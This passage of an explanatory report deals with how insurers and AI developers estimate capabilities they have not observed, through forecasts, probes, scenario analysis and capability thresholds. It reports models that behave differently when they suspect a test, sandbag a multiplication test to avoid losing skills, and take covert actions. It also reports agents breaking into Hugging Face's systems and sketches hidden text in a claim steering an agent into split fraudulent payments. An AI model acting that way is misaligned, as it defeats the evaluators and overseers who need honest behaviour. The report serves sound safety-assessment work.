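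More realistic tests help for a while. Longterm Wiki reports that Petri 2.0, a tool for automated alignment tests, reduced models' awareness of being tested by 47.3% with a component that checks how realistic the test looks. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify, for example because a simulated tool returns something a real one wouldn't. Using real conversations from production doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to simulate the tools. If the insurer's dummy payment system confirms every transfer in the same fraction of a second, a future agent might notice.

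A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to an assessment only if it changes what the model does. In one comparison, OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings less often in tests than in similar production settings. The company's experiments suggest that this is related to what a model thinks a test is for. At the insurer, an agent that thought a test claim was a puzzle might split the payment to solve it, but follow the approval rule with real claimants. The test would then show a real capability but overstate the agent's propensity to use it.

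Models that did better in the tests OpenAI compared generally did better in production too. An insurer choosing between two agents could still use such results to rank them, but it would be unwise to copy the failure rates from the tests into its register.

### Anecdotes and controls

Many of these findings come from research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that a system's developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise this research and compare it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes such as Nim Chimpsky. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and were quick to credit animals with human traits. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming, along with weak theory and too few control conditions.

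The criticism applies to some of the evidence on evaluation awareness. One transcript in which a model writes that it may be in a test doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the model would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected one. The model might write such a remark just because it learned from millions of pages about AI, many of which discuss testing.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes OpenAI's interpretation of transcripts published as examples of metagaming. One comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, so remarks about testing are hardly surprising there. A reply quoted on the same page points out that the study had not called metagaming harmful in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare in training during the period in question.

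Counting every sample, as Apollo and OpenAI did during the o3 run, addresses the complaint about anecdotes but not the one about controls. A model's written awareness of being tested and its good behaviour could rise together because something else, such as better reasoning, causes both. Researchers have to change the awareness while keeping the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

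A 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being evaluated. The study also tested a form of training meant to reduce covert actions, which fell sharply afterwards. Given the finding on awareness, the researchers could not rule out that part of the drop came from models recognising the tests. Longterm Wiki reports that o3's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5% with that training.

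Anthropic studied the question by identifying internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicious or fake material and suppressing them. According to Longterm Wiki, the model's written awareness of being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on which patterns were suppressed, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing part of a model might make it behave erratically, so the result is convincing only to the extent that suppressing unrelated patterns has a smaller effect. Still, this is the kind of experiment the critics asked for, and its result agrees with Apollo's.

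These experiments show that awareness can change behaviour in some models and tests. The direction of the change varies, as OpenAI's comparison with production shows, and nobody has established how large the effect is for an agent doing ordinary office work. Anthropic concedes part of the criticism in its recommendations. According to Kumari, it asks developers to distinguish tests that observe what a model does from tests that establish what caused the behaviour.

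### Deliberate underperformance

Most of these experiments concern how a model behaves. For a capability test, the narrower question is whether the model is sandbagging (scoring below its ability).

Meinke and colleagues (2024), at Apollo Research, produced this kind of underperformance in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave models multiplication problems along with documents describing the consequences of the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% correctly when the documents gave it a reason to do well, and 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. The first condition, the control, shows that the model could do the multiplication. However, the researchers gave the model an explicit reason to fail, which ordinary capability tests don't do.

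Underperformance is much harder to identify when researchers have not set it up themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results are a recent example. According to thezvi's summary of the system card, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the lower of two levels of biological risk, and slightly better overall on the tests for the higher level. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mix of gains and losses. Thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well.

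That is possible, but more ordinary explanations also fit the results. The evaluators may have used different prompts, tools or scoring rules, and the examples earlier in this section show that any of these can change a score by more than most disagreements between laboratories. Scores on some tests may also have been too close to the maximum to rise much. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to give the model the same questions under the same conditions while changing only the signs that it was in a test, or train it on examples and see whether its score jumped. More questions of the same kind would not help much, because Mahran's theorem implies that a sufficiently discerning model could answer them just as a weaker one would.

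Developers now acknowledge this uncertainty in their own documents. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skills needed to act undetected. It lists among the limitations of this argument that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

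Without access to the model's internals, the insurer can't run most of the experiments that would settle the matter. A simpler check is to give the agent two otherwise identical sets of claims, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. If the agent splits payments in only one set, the insurer's test results don't carry over directly to live claims. If it behaves the same way in both, the signs may not affect it, or it may have recognised both sets as tests.

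## How assessors estimate capabilities they have not observed

The insurer's team may never find a test that settles whether its agent could carry out a payment fraud, but it still has to record a likelihood. Assessors who can't observe a capability have to estimate it from other evidence: how far past tests fell short, how quickly models have improved, what a model's internals contain, what similar systems have done, and what informed people expect. None of these gives a precise figure, but they tend to go wrong for different reasons, so a team learns more from several than from one.

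### Strong elicitation with a safety margin

The most direct method is to take the best result testers can get, add an allowance for what they missed, and use the higher figure for planning. To do this, assessors need a thorough test and some record of how much earlier tests underestimated capabilities.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports one such shortfall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with the paper's deliberately simple harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness known to use that model.

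Suppose the insurer's testers get the agent to complete a fraud in 10% of attempts and want to allow for a shortfall as large as Claude's, whose success rate rose from 33% to 62.2%. They can adjust the odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Claude's odds rose from 0.33/0.67, or 0.49, to 0.622/0.378, or 1.65, which is a factor of 3.3. The agent's 10% corresponds to odds of 0.11, and multiplying by 3.3 gives 0.37, which is a 27% chance of success. Adjusting the odds never gives a chance above 100%, whereas adding 29 percentage points to a result of 80%, or multiplying it by 62.2/33, would.

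The factor is hard to choose because the same arithmetic gives very different results for two other improvements: the sentence that Kojima and colleagues added to GPT-3's prompt and the new harness in Barnett and Thiergart's example.

| Improvement | Success before and after | Factor in odds | What a 10% result becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better harness for software problems (Pimpale and colleagues) | 33% to 62.2% | 3.3 | 27% |
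| One added sentence (Kojima and colleagues) | 17.7% to 78.7% | 17 | 66% |
| New harness for exploiting a software flaw (Barnett and Thiergart) | 5% to 71% | 47 | 84% |

Researchers are more likely to publish large improvements than small ones, so the usual factor is probably towards the lower end. A team that has already tried several harnesses and many prompts should also need a smaller margin than one that tried a single simple prompt. Both points are reasons to prefer a factor of 3 over one of 47, but they don't determine an exact factor.

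A margin doesn't help if the testers never succeeded, because any multiple of zero is zero. The team can instead apply the margin to the upper bound from the rule of three. After 3,000 failed attempts, that bound is 0.1%, and a factor of 47 raises it to about 4.5%. No such margin covers an ability that the agent withholds, because withholding doesn't depend on the quality of the harness.

### Extrapolation from earlier and smaller models

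A team can estimate what the next model will be able to do from how performance has improved across earlier ones. Ordinary scaling laws relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. They work within one model family, which usually has only three to five models, and using them requires training figures that many companies keep secret.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided both limits in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by using benchmark results from existing models. They collected 77 models from 21 families and found that three combined scores accounted for about 97% of the variation in the results. One score, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% and works as a measure of general ability. The other two mostly reflect reasoning and programming.

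Their method has two steps:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

P ≈ σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here C is training computation and S is the model's set of combined scores. The constants θ and ν describe how efficiently the model's family turns computation into ability. P is the success rate on the task of interest, β is the weight of each score for that task, and α is the task's difficulty. If a developer keeps C secret, researchers skip the first equation and calculate S directly from benchmark results.

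The function σ is S-shaped, which is why an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose the ability to commit a payment fraud depends on a single score, with the invented values β = 2 and α = −8.

| Model's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

A team that made 100 attempts with each of the two weakest models would probably see no successes with the weakest and two with the next. It might reasonably decide that the ability wasn't worth tracking, even though a model two steps further on would succeed half the time.

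Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to 47 weaker models and predicting the results of 30 stronger ones. It worked well on tasks where other researchers had described abilities as emerging unpredictably, and much better than predictions based on training computation. On two agent benchmarks, they left out the best models and accurately predicted GPT-4's scores from the weaker ones. They also published predictions before models such as Llama 3.1 405B were released, and these proved accurate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also describes the observational laws as more accurate than those based on computation or model size.

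The models in these checks are now old, and the method has limits that better data wouldn't remove. It needs a task that can be scored and weaker models that sometimes succeed at it. If every model so far has scored zero, a curve that rises sharply next year fits the data as well as one that never rises. The method also estimates only how often a model succeeds when it is trying, not how often it would do the task unasked.

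Pimpale and colleagues adapted the approach to forecast the performance of the best available model at a given date. They tested six methods on 38 models by fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The most accurate method used release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. Replacing the ability score with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, gave an error of about 9.5 points. Predicting the benchmark score directly from the date gave an error of 12.5 points. Few of the models were the best available when released, so these error figures are rough.

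Pimpale and colleagues then used the Chatbot Arena version of the method, because nearly every leading model has a rating there, to forecast results for January 2026. They expected agents to score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with the best one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected 55% and 66%, and thought the gap was smaller because fewer people had worked on improving agents for it. The 33-point gap on SWE-bench is more than three times the method's typical error, so an assessor who gets the trend right can still be badly wrong about what people will do with the model. The researchers also left out the gains from giving models more computation at the time of use, and warned that their forecasts might be too low.

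### A model's internal representations

Behavioural tests can't reveal an ability that a model doesn't display, but examining the model's internals might. A language model turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. Researchers can search the activations for information that the answer leaves out.

Suppose the supplier runs the insurer's model on 1,000 invoices, half of them forged, and records the model's activations for each. The supplier trains a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the activations from 800 invoices and tests it on the other 200. If the probe classifies 190 correctly while the model, when asked, calls nearly every invoice genuine, the model's activations contain information about forgery that is missing from its replies.

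The supplier still has to rule out trivial explanations, such as the probe having learned to measure length because the forged invoices were all shorter. Even a sound result shows only that the information is present in the model, which may be unable to produce a forgery or may never use the information. A failed probe is weaker evidence still, since the information could be in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. Researchers learn more when they alter a pattern inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5's patterns for suspicious material.

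Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, include analysis of a model's internals among the evidence an assessor should collect, but they don't expect it to be enough on its own. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. An insurer can use internal evidence to adjust its estimate up or down, but the initial estimate has to come from another source. An insurer that rents access to the model can't collect internal evidence itself and has to ask the supplier for it.

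### Comparison with similar systems

Assessors can take that starting point from similar systems. Say an industry group has tested ten AI claims agents with payment tools, and testers got two of them to carry out a fraud. The insurer could start with a 20% chance that its own agent can do the same. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to 56%.

Deciding which systems are similar matters more than the arithmetic. Agents from one supplier may run on different models, and two models with nearly the same name may behave differently, as Gray Swan's results for the Gemini 4 family showed. If a few scores explain most of the variation between models, as Ruan and colleagues found, the insurer may match abilities better by looking for agents whose models have similar benchmark profiles, whoever made them. The insurer still has to compare the agents' harnesses,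 permissions and propensities separately.

Deliberate tests are a better source for this comparison than other customers' clean records, since companies have reasons to keep their losses quiet.

### Scenarios and expert judgement

Some estimates are not based on a test result or trend. The insurer can't look up how often someone will attempt a kind of fraud that nobody has committed yet, so it has to ask people who know about fraud, payments and language models, and structure their answers.

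Probabilistic risk assessment provides one. Engineers break an accident into a sequence of events, estimate the probability of each and combine them. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a sequence of failures would damage a reactor's core. Wisakanto and colleagues changed it in three ways to suit AI:

- Assessors list hazards by going through what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, instead of starting from the hazards people usually mention. The claims agent can write persuasive letters, knows the approval rules and can make payments, and each combination of these deserves a question.
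- They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage.
- They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each band.

The output is a report card of estimated risks with the reasoning attached, so a critic can dispute a particular step. But the bands widen quickly when an assessor multiplies them. Suppose the insurer estimates a 1% to 10% yearly chance of a manipulation attempt, a 10% to 100% chance that the agent goes along with it, and a 10% to 100% chance that the payment controls miss it. The combined chance is between 0.01% and 10% a year, so a $5 million fraud has an expected cost of $500 to $500,000 a year. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, since all three estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. But that can happen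 if, for example, the control that checks payments runs on the same model as the agent, because text that manipulates the agent may also get past the control.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. The paper is about catastrophic risks and is meant for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, but an insurer could use any of the ten techniques.

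| Stage | Technique | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Find risks | Scenario analysis | Describe a future, such as the agent paying claims overnight, and look for risks in it |
| | Fishbone method | Start from a large theft and keep asking how it might occur |
| | Typologies and taxonomies | Compare the register with published categories of risk |
| Analyse them | Causal mapping | Draw how workload, staffing and the agent's permissions affect one another |
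| | Delphi technique | Collect experts' estimates anonymously, share the reasons and ask again |
| | Cross-impact analysis | Ask how much one event, such as a model update, changes the chance of another |
| | Bow tie analysis | Draw a fraud's causes and consequences, with the controls against each |
| | System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways a control could fail to have its intended effect |
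| Judge them | Checklists | Give staff standard questions for routine changes |
| | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and consequence |

Koessler and Schuett recommend typologies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices most strongly, and advise against relying on any one technique. They recommend system-theoretic process analysis less strongly, but it suits the split payment unusually well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that complex systems often fail through unexpected interactions between parts that each work correctly. When the agent splits a payment, the payment form accepts a valid amount and the approval rule is correctly not triggered, so a search for broken parts would find nothing.

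These techniques produce organised opinion. The Delphi technique keeps the most senior person from determining everyone else's answer, but it can't help if nobody in the group knows how hidden instructions work. Koessler and Schuett say that the ten techniques are not sufficient and that companies should also test models for dangerous capabilities and propensities.

### The Lucretius problem and dark speculation

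Experts also draw on what they have seen, so they may treat the worst case on record as the worst that could happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. If the insurer's largest loss from an AI error so far is $12,000, its team may treat that as the most it could lose.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining storytelling with insurance underwriting. It sorts catastrophic events into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined, and those nobody has thought of. An assessor can't put a probability on an event that nobody has described, so the process moves events from the third group into the second. An agency writes a detailed account of one catastrophe, and underwriters, working separately, estimate its probability and the loss it would cause. The agency then combines these estimates with those for observed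 events, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues take as their model the US programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to price attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. This detail lets an insurer look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers under the plume. The programme mainly asks for the size of the loss, but Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability, which is harder to estimate and for which the Atlanta exercise offers little precedent.

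The claims insurer might write a smaller story. On the Friday before a long weekend, a claimant uploads a repair estimate containing hidden text. The agent reads it, reopens 1,000 old claims and pays a little under $5,000 on each to accounts the fraudster controls. No single payment needs approval, and by the time the office reopens on Tuesday, about $5 million has gone. The team would not have learned from a vaguer entry, such as "payment fraud", that its approval limit would not prevent this loss, or that a limit on the weekend's total would prevent most of it. Carpenter and colleagues likewise want each story to include a point at which someone could have changed the outcome.

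They also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. If a catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, the expected yearly loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who skips the exercise might still think of the scenario, with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is off by:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

If the weekend fraud has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $5 million, the expected annual loss is $50,000. If π is 30%, the unspeculative analyst underestimates this loss by $35,000 on average.

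The formula measures this error against the speculator's own estimate, so it can't show that the speculator is right. If the underwriters' 1% should have been 0.01%, the analyst who never thought of the fraud was closer to the truth. Carpenter and colleagues address this danger by keeping the storytellers apart from the underwriters, so that someone can read a frightening story and still give it a probability near zero. They acknowledge that the process can make matters worse if the underwriters are as anxious as the storytellers, and suggest that trying the method is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

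They also name several possible problems with it. People tend to imagine events that resemble familiar ones or make a dramatic story. The mathematics treats catastrophes as independent, although a newly discovered exploit might cause several in a row. Publishing the scenarios could teach attackers something. A team that has written thirty scenarios may become too confident that it has thought of everything.

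### How capability forecasts have fared

Some forecasts of AI capabilities are now old enough to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a contest held from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, but they did worse on AI. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated progress on three benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long passages. The superforecasters underestimated it most, so skill at forecasting in general evidently didn't make up for knowing less about AI.

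Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and the machine-learning research benchmark RE-Bench, and fairly close for two other benchmarks. On Cybench it was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI guesses that this was partly because forecasters felt the tasks were hard and didn't extend the existing trend.

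A median forecast can also hide a lot of disagreement. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel whose median forecasts were low, though its members differed widely. The most optimistic quarter of its superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% accuracy by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test.

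Summaries of such surveys can be contentious. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to how the institute presented its February 2026 survey result on when AI will outperform the best human forecasters, and argues that the full report supports a very different conclusion. A risk team that uses a number from such a survey should also read the question and the spread of answers.

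This record is short, and its questions aren't independent, since one strong model can raise scores on several benchmarks at once. Still, the clear misses were all underestimates. A team that relies on an expert median should therefore check what it would do if the ability were much greater than forecast, and should compare the median with a simple extension of the trend. The record may also make expert judgement look better than it is, because forecasters can follow published benchmark scores, but no one publishes regularly updated scores for how well claims agents commit fraud.

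### The insurer's agent, assessed both ways

All the numbers in this insurer example are invented. The team first assesses only what it has observed. The agent handles 240,000 claims a year and gets 4% of the summaries wrong, which is 9,600 errors. Handlers miss 5% of those, or 480, and each missed error costs $100 on average.

It then adds the weekend fraud. The 20% chance that the agent can carry it out comes from the ten comparable agents. The 5% yearly chance that somebody sends the right kind of manipulation comes from a Delphi exercise in which fraud investigators took it as given that the agent was vulnerable. The loss comes from the scenario.

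| Risk | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries (observed) | 240,000 × 4% × 5% × $100 | $48,000 |
| Payment fraud by manipulation (unobserved) | 20% × 5% × $5 million | $50,000 |

The two losses are almost equal on average, but they differ in how often they occur. Wrong summaries cost the insurer about $48,000 every year. The fraud costs nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $5 million in the other, so a team could leave it out of its assessments for a decade and think it had been right to do so.

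The 20% is also the least certain number in the table. The interval estimated from the ten agents runs from about 3% to 56%, and the agents weren't a random sample, so the team tries values from 2% to 60%. The expected loss then ranges from $5,000 to $150,000. An assessor could choose the low end to justify ignoring the fraud or the high end to justify a larger budget.

A payment limit makes the choice less important. Suppose ordinary software outside the agent adds up its payments and blocks any that would take a weekend's total above $500,000 until a person has checked. The insurer's maximum loss in the scenario falls by 90%, and so does its expected loss, whatever the probability.

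| Chance that the agent can carry out the fraud | Expected yearly loss without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $500 |
| 20% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 60% | $150,000 | $15,000 |

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of design. They don't think testing can currently establish high confidence in an AI component, so they surround it with simpler, conventional components that people can check thoroughly. The limit works whether the agent is incapable of fraud, capable but reluctant, or hiding the ability. But it protects only against harms someone has defined in advance, and it would not stop the agent from emailing claims files to a stranger.

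If the limit costs $10,000 a year in weekend checks, the expected savings are $45,000 at a probability of 20% but only $4,500 at 2%. The checks pay for themselves once the probability is above about 4.4%. The team only has to decide whether the probability is above that level, not agree on 20%, and the evidence from the ten agents suggests that it probably is.

The same method gives a very different result for a less powerful system. Suppose the insurer also has a classifier that labels incoming claims as motor, home or travel and has no access to email or payments. A claimant might trick it into applying the wrong label, and a handler would then have to move the file. Even if the team keeps the 20% and 5% estimates and allows $2,000 for the handler's time, the expected loss is $20 a year. The unobserved row adds almost nothing for this system, so the team can reasonably work from its record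 of errors. That would change if the insurer began automatically paying all claims with a particular label, because a wrong label could then trigger a payment.

The supplier holds much of the evidence that could narrow the 2% to 60% range. The insurer can ask it:

- Which model and harness does the agent use, and did anyone test that combination with a payment tool?
- How many attempts did the testers make, what were they allowed to change, and were results still improving when they stopped?
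- Did they test a version without refusals, or one with further training on the task?
- Did the model show signs of recognising the tests, and has anyone looked at its internals for abilities it didn't display?
- Have other customers' agents made payments they shouldn't have, and how would the supplier know?
- What will the next model or update change, and how much notice will customers get?

Koessler and Schuett advise companies to assess risks continuously, and the insurer can make that practical by agreeing in advance what will reopen the assessment:

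- The supplier changes the model, its memory or any other part of the harness.
- The insurer gives the agent a new tool, a higher limit or a kind of claim it hasn't handled before.
- Someone publishes a better way of drawing out or manipulating similar agents, or a comparable company reports a fraud.
- The payment limit stops a transaction that nobody can explain.
- Six months pass without any of these.

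## Where developers and laws already act on unobserved capabilities

The insurer's weekend payment limit is worth its cost once the chance of fraud passes about 4.4%, whether or not anyone has seen the agent commit fraud. Developers of the most capable AI models follow a similar rule for much larger harms. They decide in advance which safeguards a certain level of ability calls for, and they act without waiting for an incident. The law now also requires some of them to write these rules down.

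### From a threat to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company starts with a threat, such as a person with basic scientific training making a known biological weapon with a model's help. OpenAI tracks a threat closely only if it meets five conditions:

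- There is a plausible route from the model's ability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

Because of the fourth condition, no one could compile this list from past failures. OpenAI acknowledges that such threats may need significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

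For each threat, the company then describes the ability that would make it real, at one or two levels. These are its levels for cyberattacks:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
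| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, and no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

OpenAI then runs automated tests, having set beforehand the score that indicates the model may have reached the level. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best harness available. If the results are unclear, experts can examine the model more closely. An internal Safety Advisory Group then recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide.

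OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound, so a score below the mark doesn't rule out the capability. Suppose the mark is 60% and a model scores 52%. If a better harness improved the odds of success by a factor of 3.3, as one did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software problems, the score would rise to 78%. A model that scored 5% would reach only 15% with the same improvement. The test therefore gives some assurance about the weaker model but very little about the stronger one.

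According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This reverses the burden of proof used in most risk registers, where a risk without evidence gets a low score or is left out.

Taken literally, the rule would put every model over every threshold, since no finite set of tests can prove that an ability is absent. In practice, "rule out" means that the people deciding judge the model to be far enough below the threshold. Nuclear regulators have a firmer standard. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, US operators have to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The government sets that limit, whereas AI developers have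 mostly set their own. Their limits apply to what a model can do rather than to the probability of harm, because nobody can yet calculate that probability with similar confidence.

### Three decisions made on incomplete evidence

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, having released every earlier model under ASL-2. Anthropic said at the time that it had not determined whether the model needed the higher level. Its policy called for stronger protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected that it might not be able to for the next model, so it began preparing for ASL-3 early, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

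The new safeguards were narrow. Separate programs called classifiers monitored conversations for extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and blocked it. Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate questions. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief would need 100 hours to copy them, which would leave time to notice the theft. Anthropic also ruled out the need for the level above ASL-3, so it responded to its uncertainty by moving up only one level. It reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

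OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the model High for biology but said OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The test results were mixed. On questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the model did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio, an outside evaluator, that depended on searching the literature, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They found that it gave accurate, detailed answers but also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The model scored below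 o3 on another set of SecureBio's questions, but that score is weak evidence of what it could do, because the product had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after only a few seconds' thought.

OpenAI's main reason was the cumulative effect of small improvements. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each recent improvement looked minor alone. A company that compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small improvements without noticing how large the total change is. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5, which it also rated High without definitive evidence.

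Outsiders disagreed about how useful the rating was. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had proof. *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about the system card, complained that OpenAI's security standard for High models was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it. Both can be right, since a company can choose the correct rating and still do too little about it.

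On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning whenever the model used tools.

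OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much computation and time such precautions take. The company estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation of the work it covered. It had also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's reasons for these delays included both the unresolved test results and an incident in July, when agents running on another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

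On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, based on evidence described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). The model scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built a working attack that escaped from a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

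By then the capability had been observed. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have worked with Astra under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. Neither company had comparable confirmation when it made the two biology decisions. One confirmed case out of three can't show how often such precautions prove necessary, especially when the company that took the precaution also ran the tests.

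The Astra case also exposed a weakness in company policies, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it, designed the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. Its framework called for a halt to development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but some work on Astra continued while OpenAI specified new ones. OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. It did delay its own product, which is some evidence that the framework had force. By November it also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release, and it had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

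A company can also change its commitment before it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether it pauses may therefore depend on other companies' models as well as its own. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI's framework similarly allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk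 and stay more protective than the other developer.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The European Union's AI Act can place extra duties on developers before they find a dangerous ability in their models. These duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include models with high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

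Developers can estimate this number before training begins. For a standard language model, it is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

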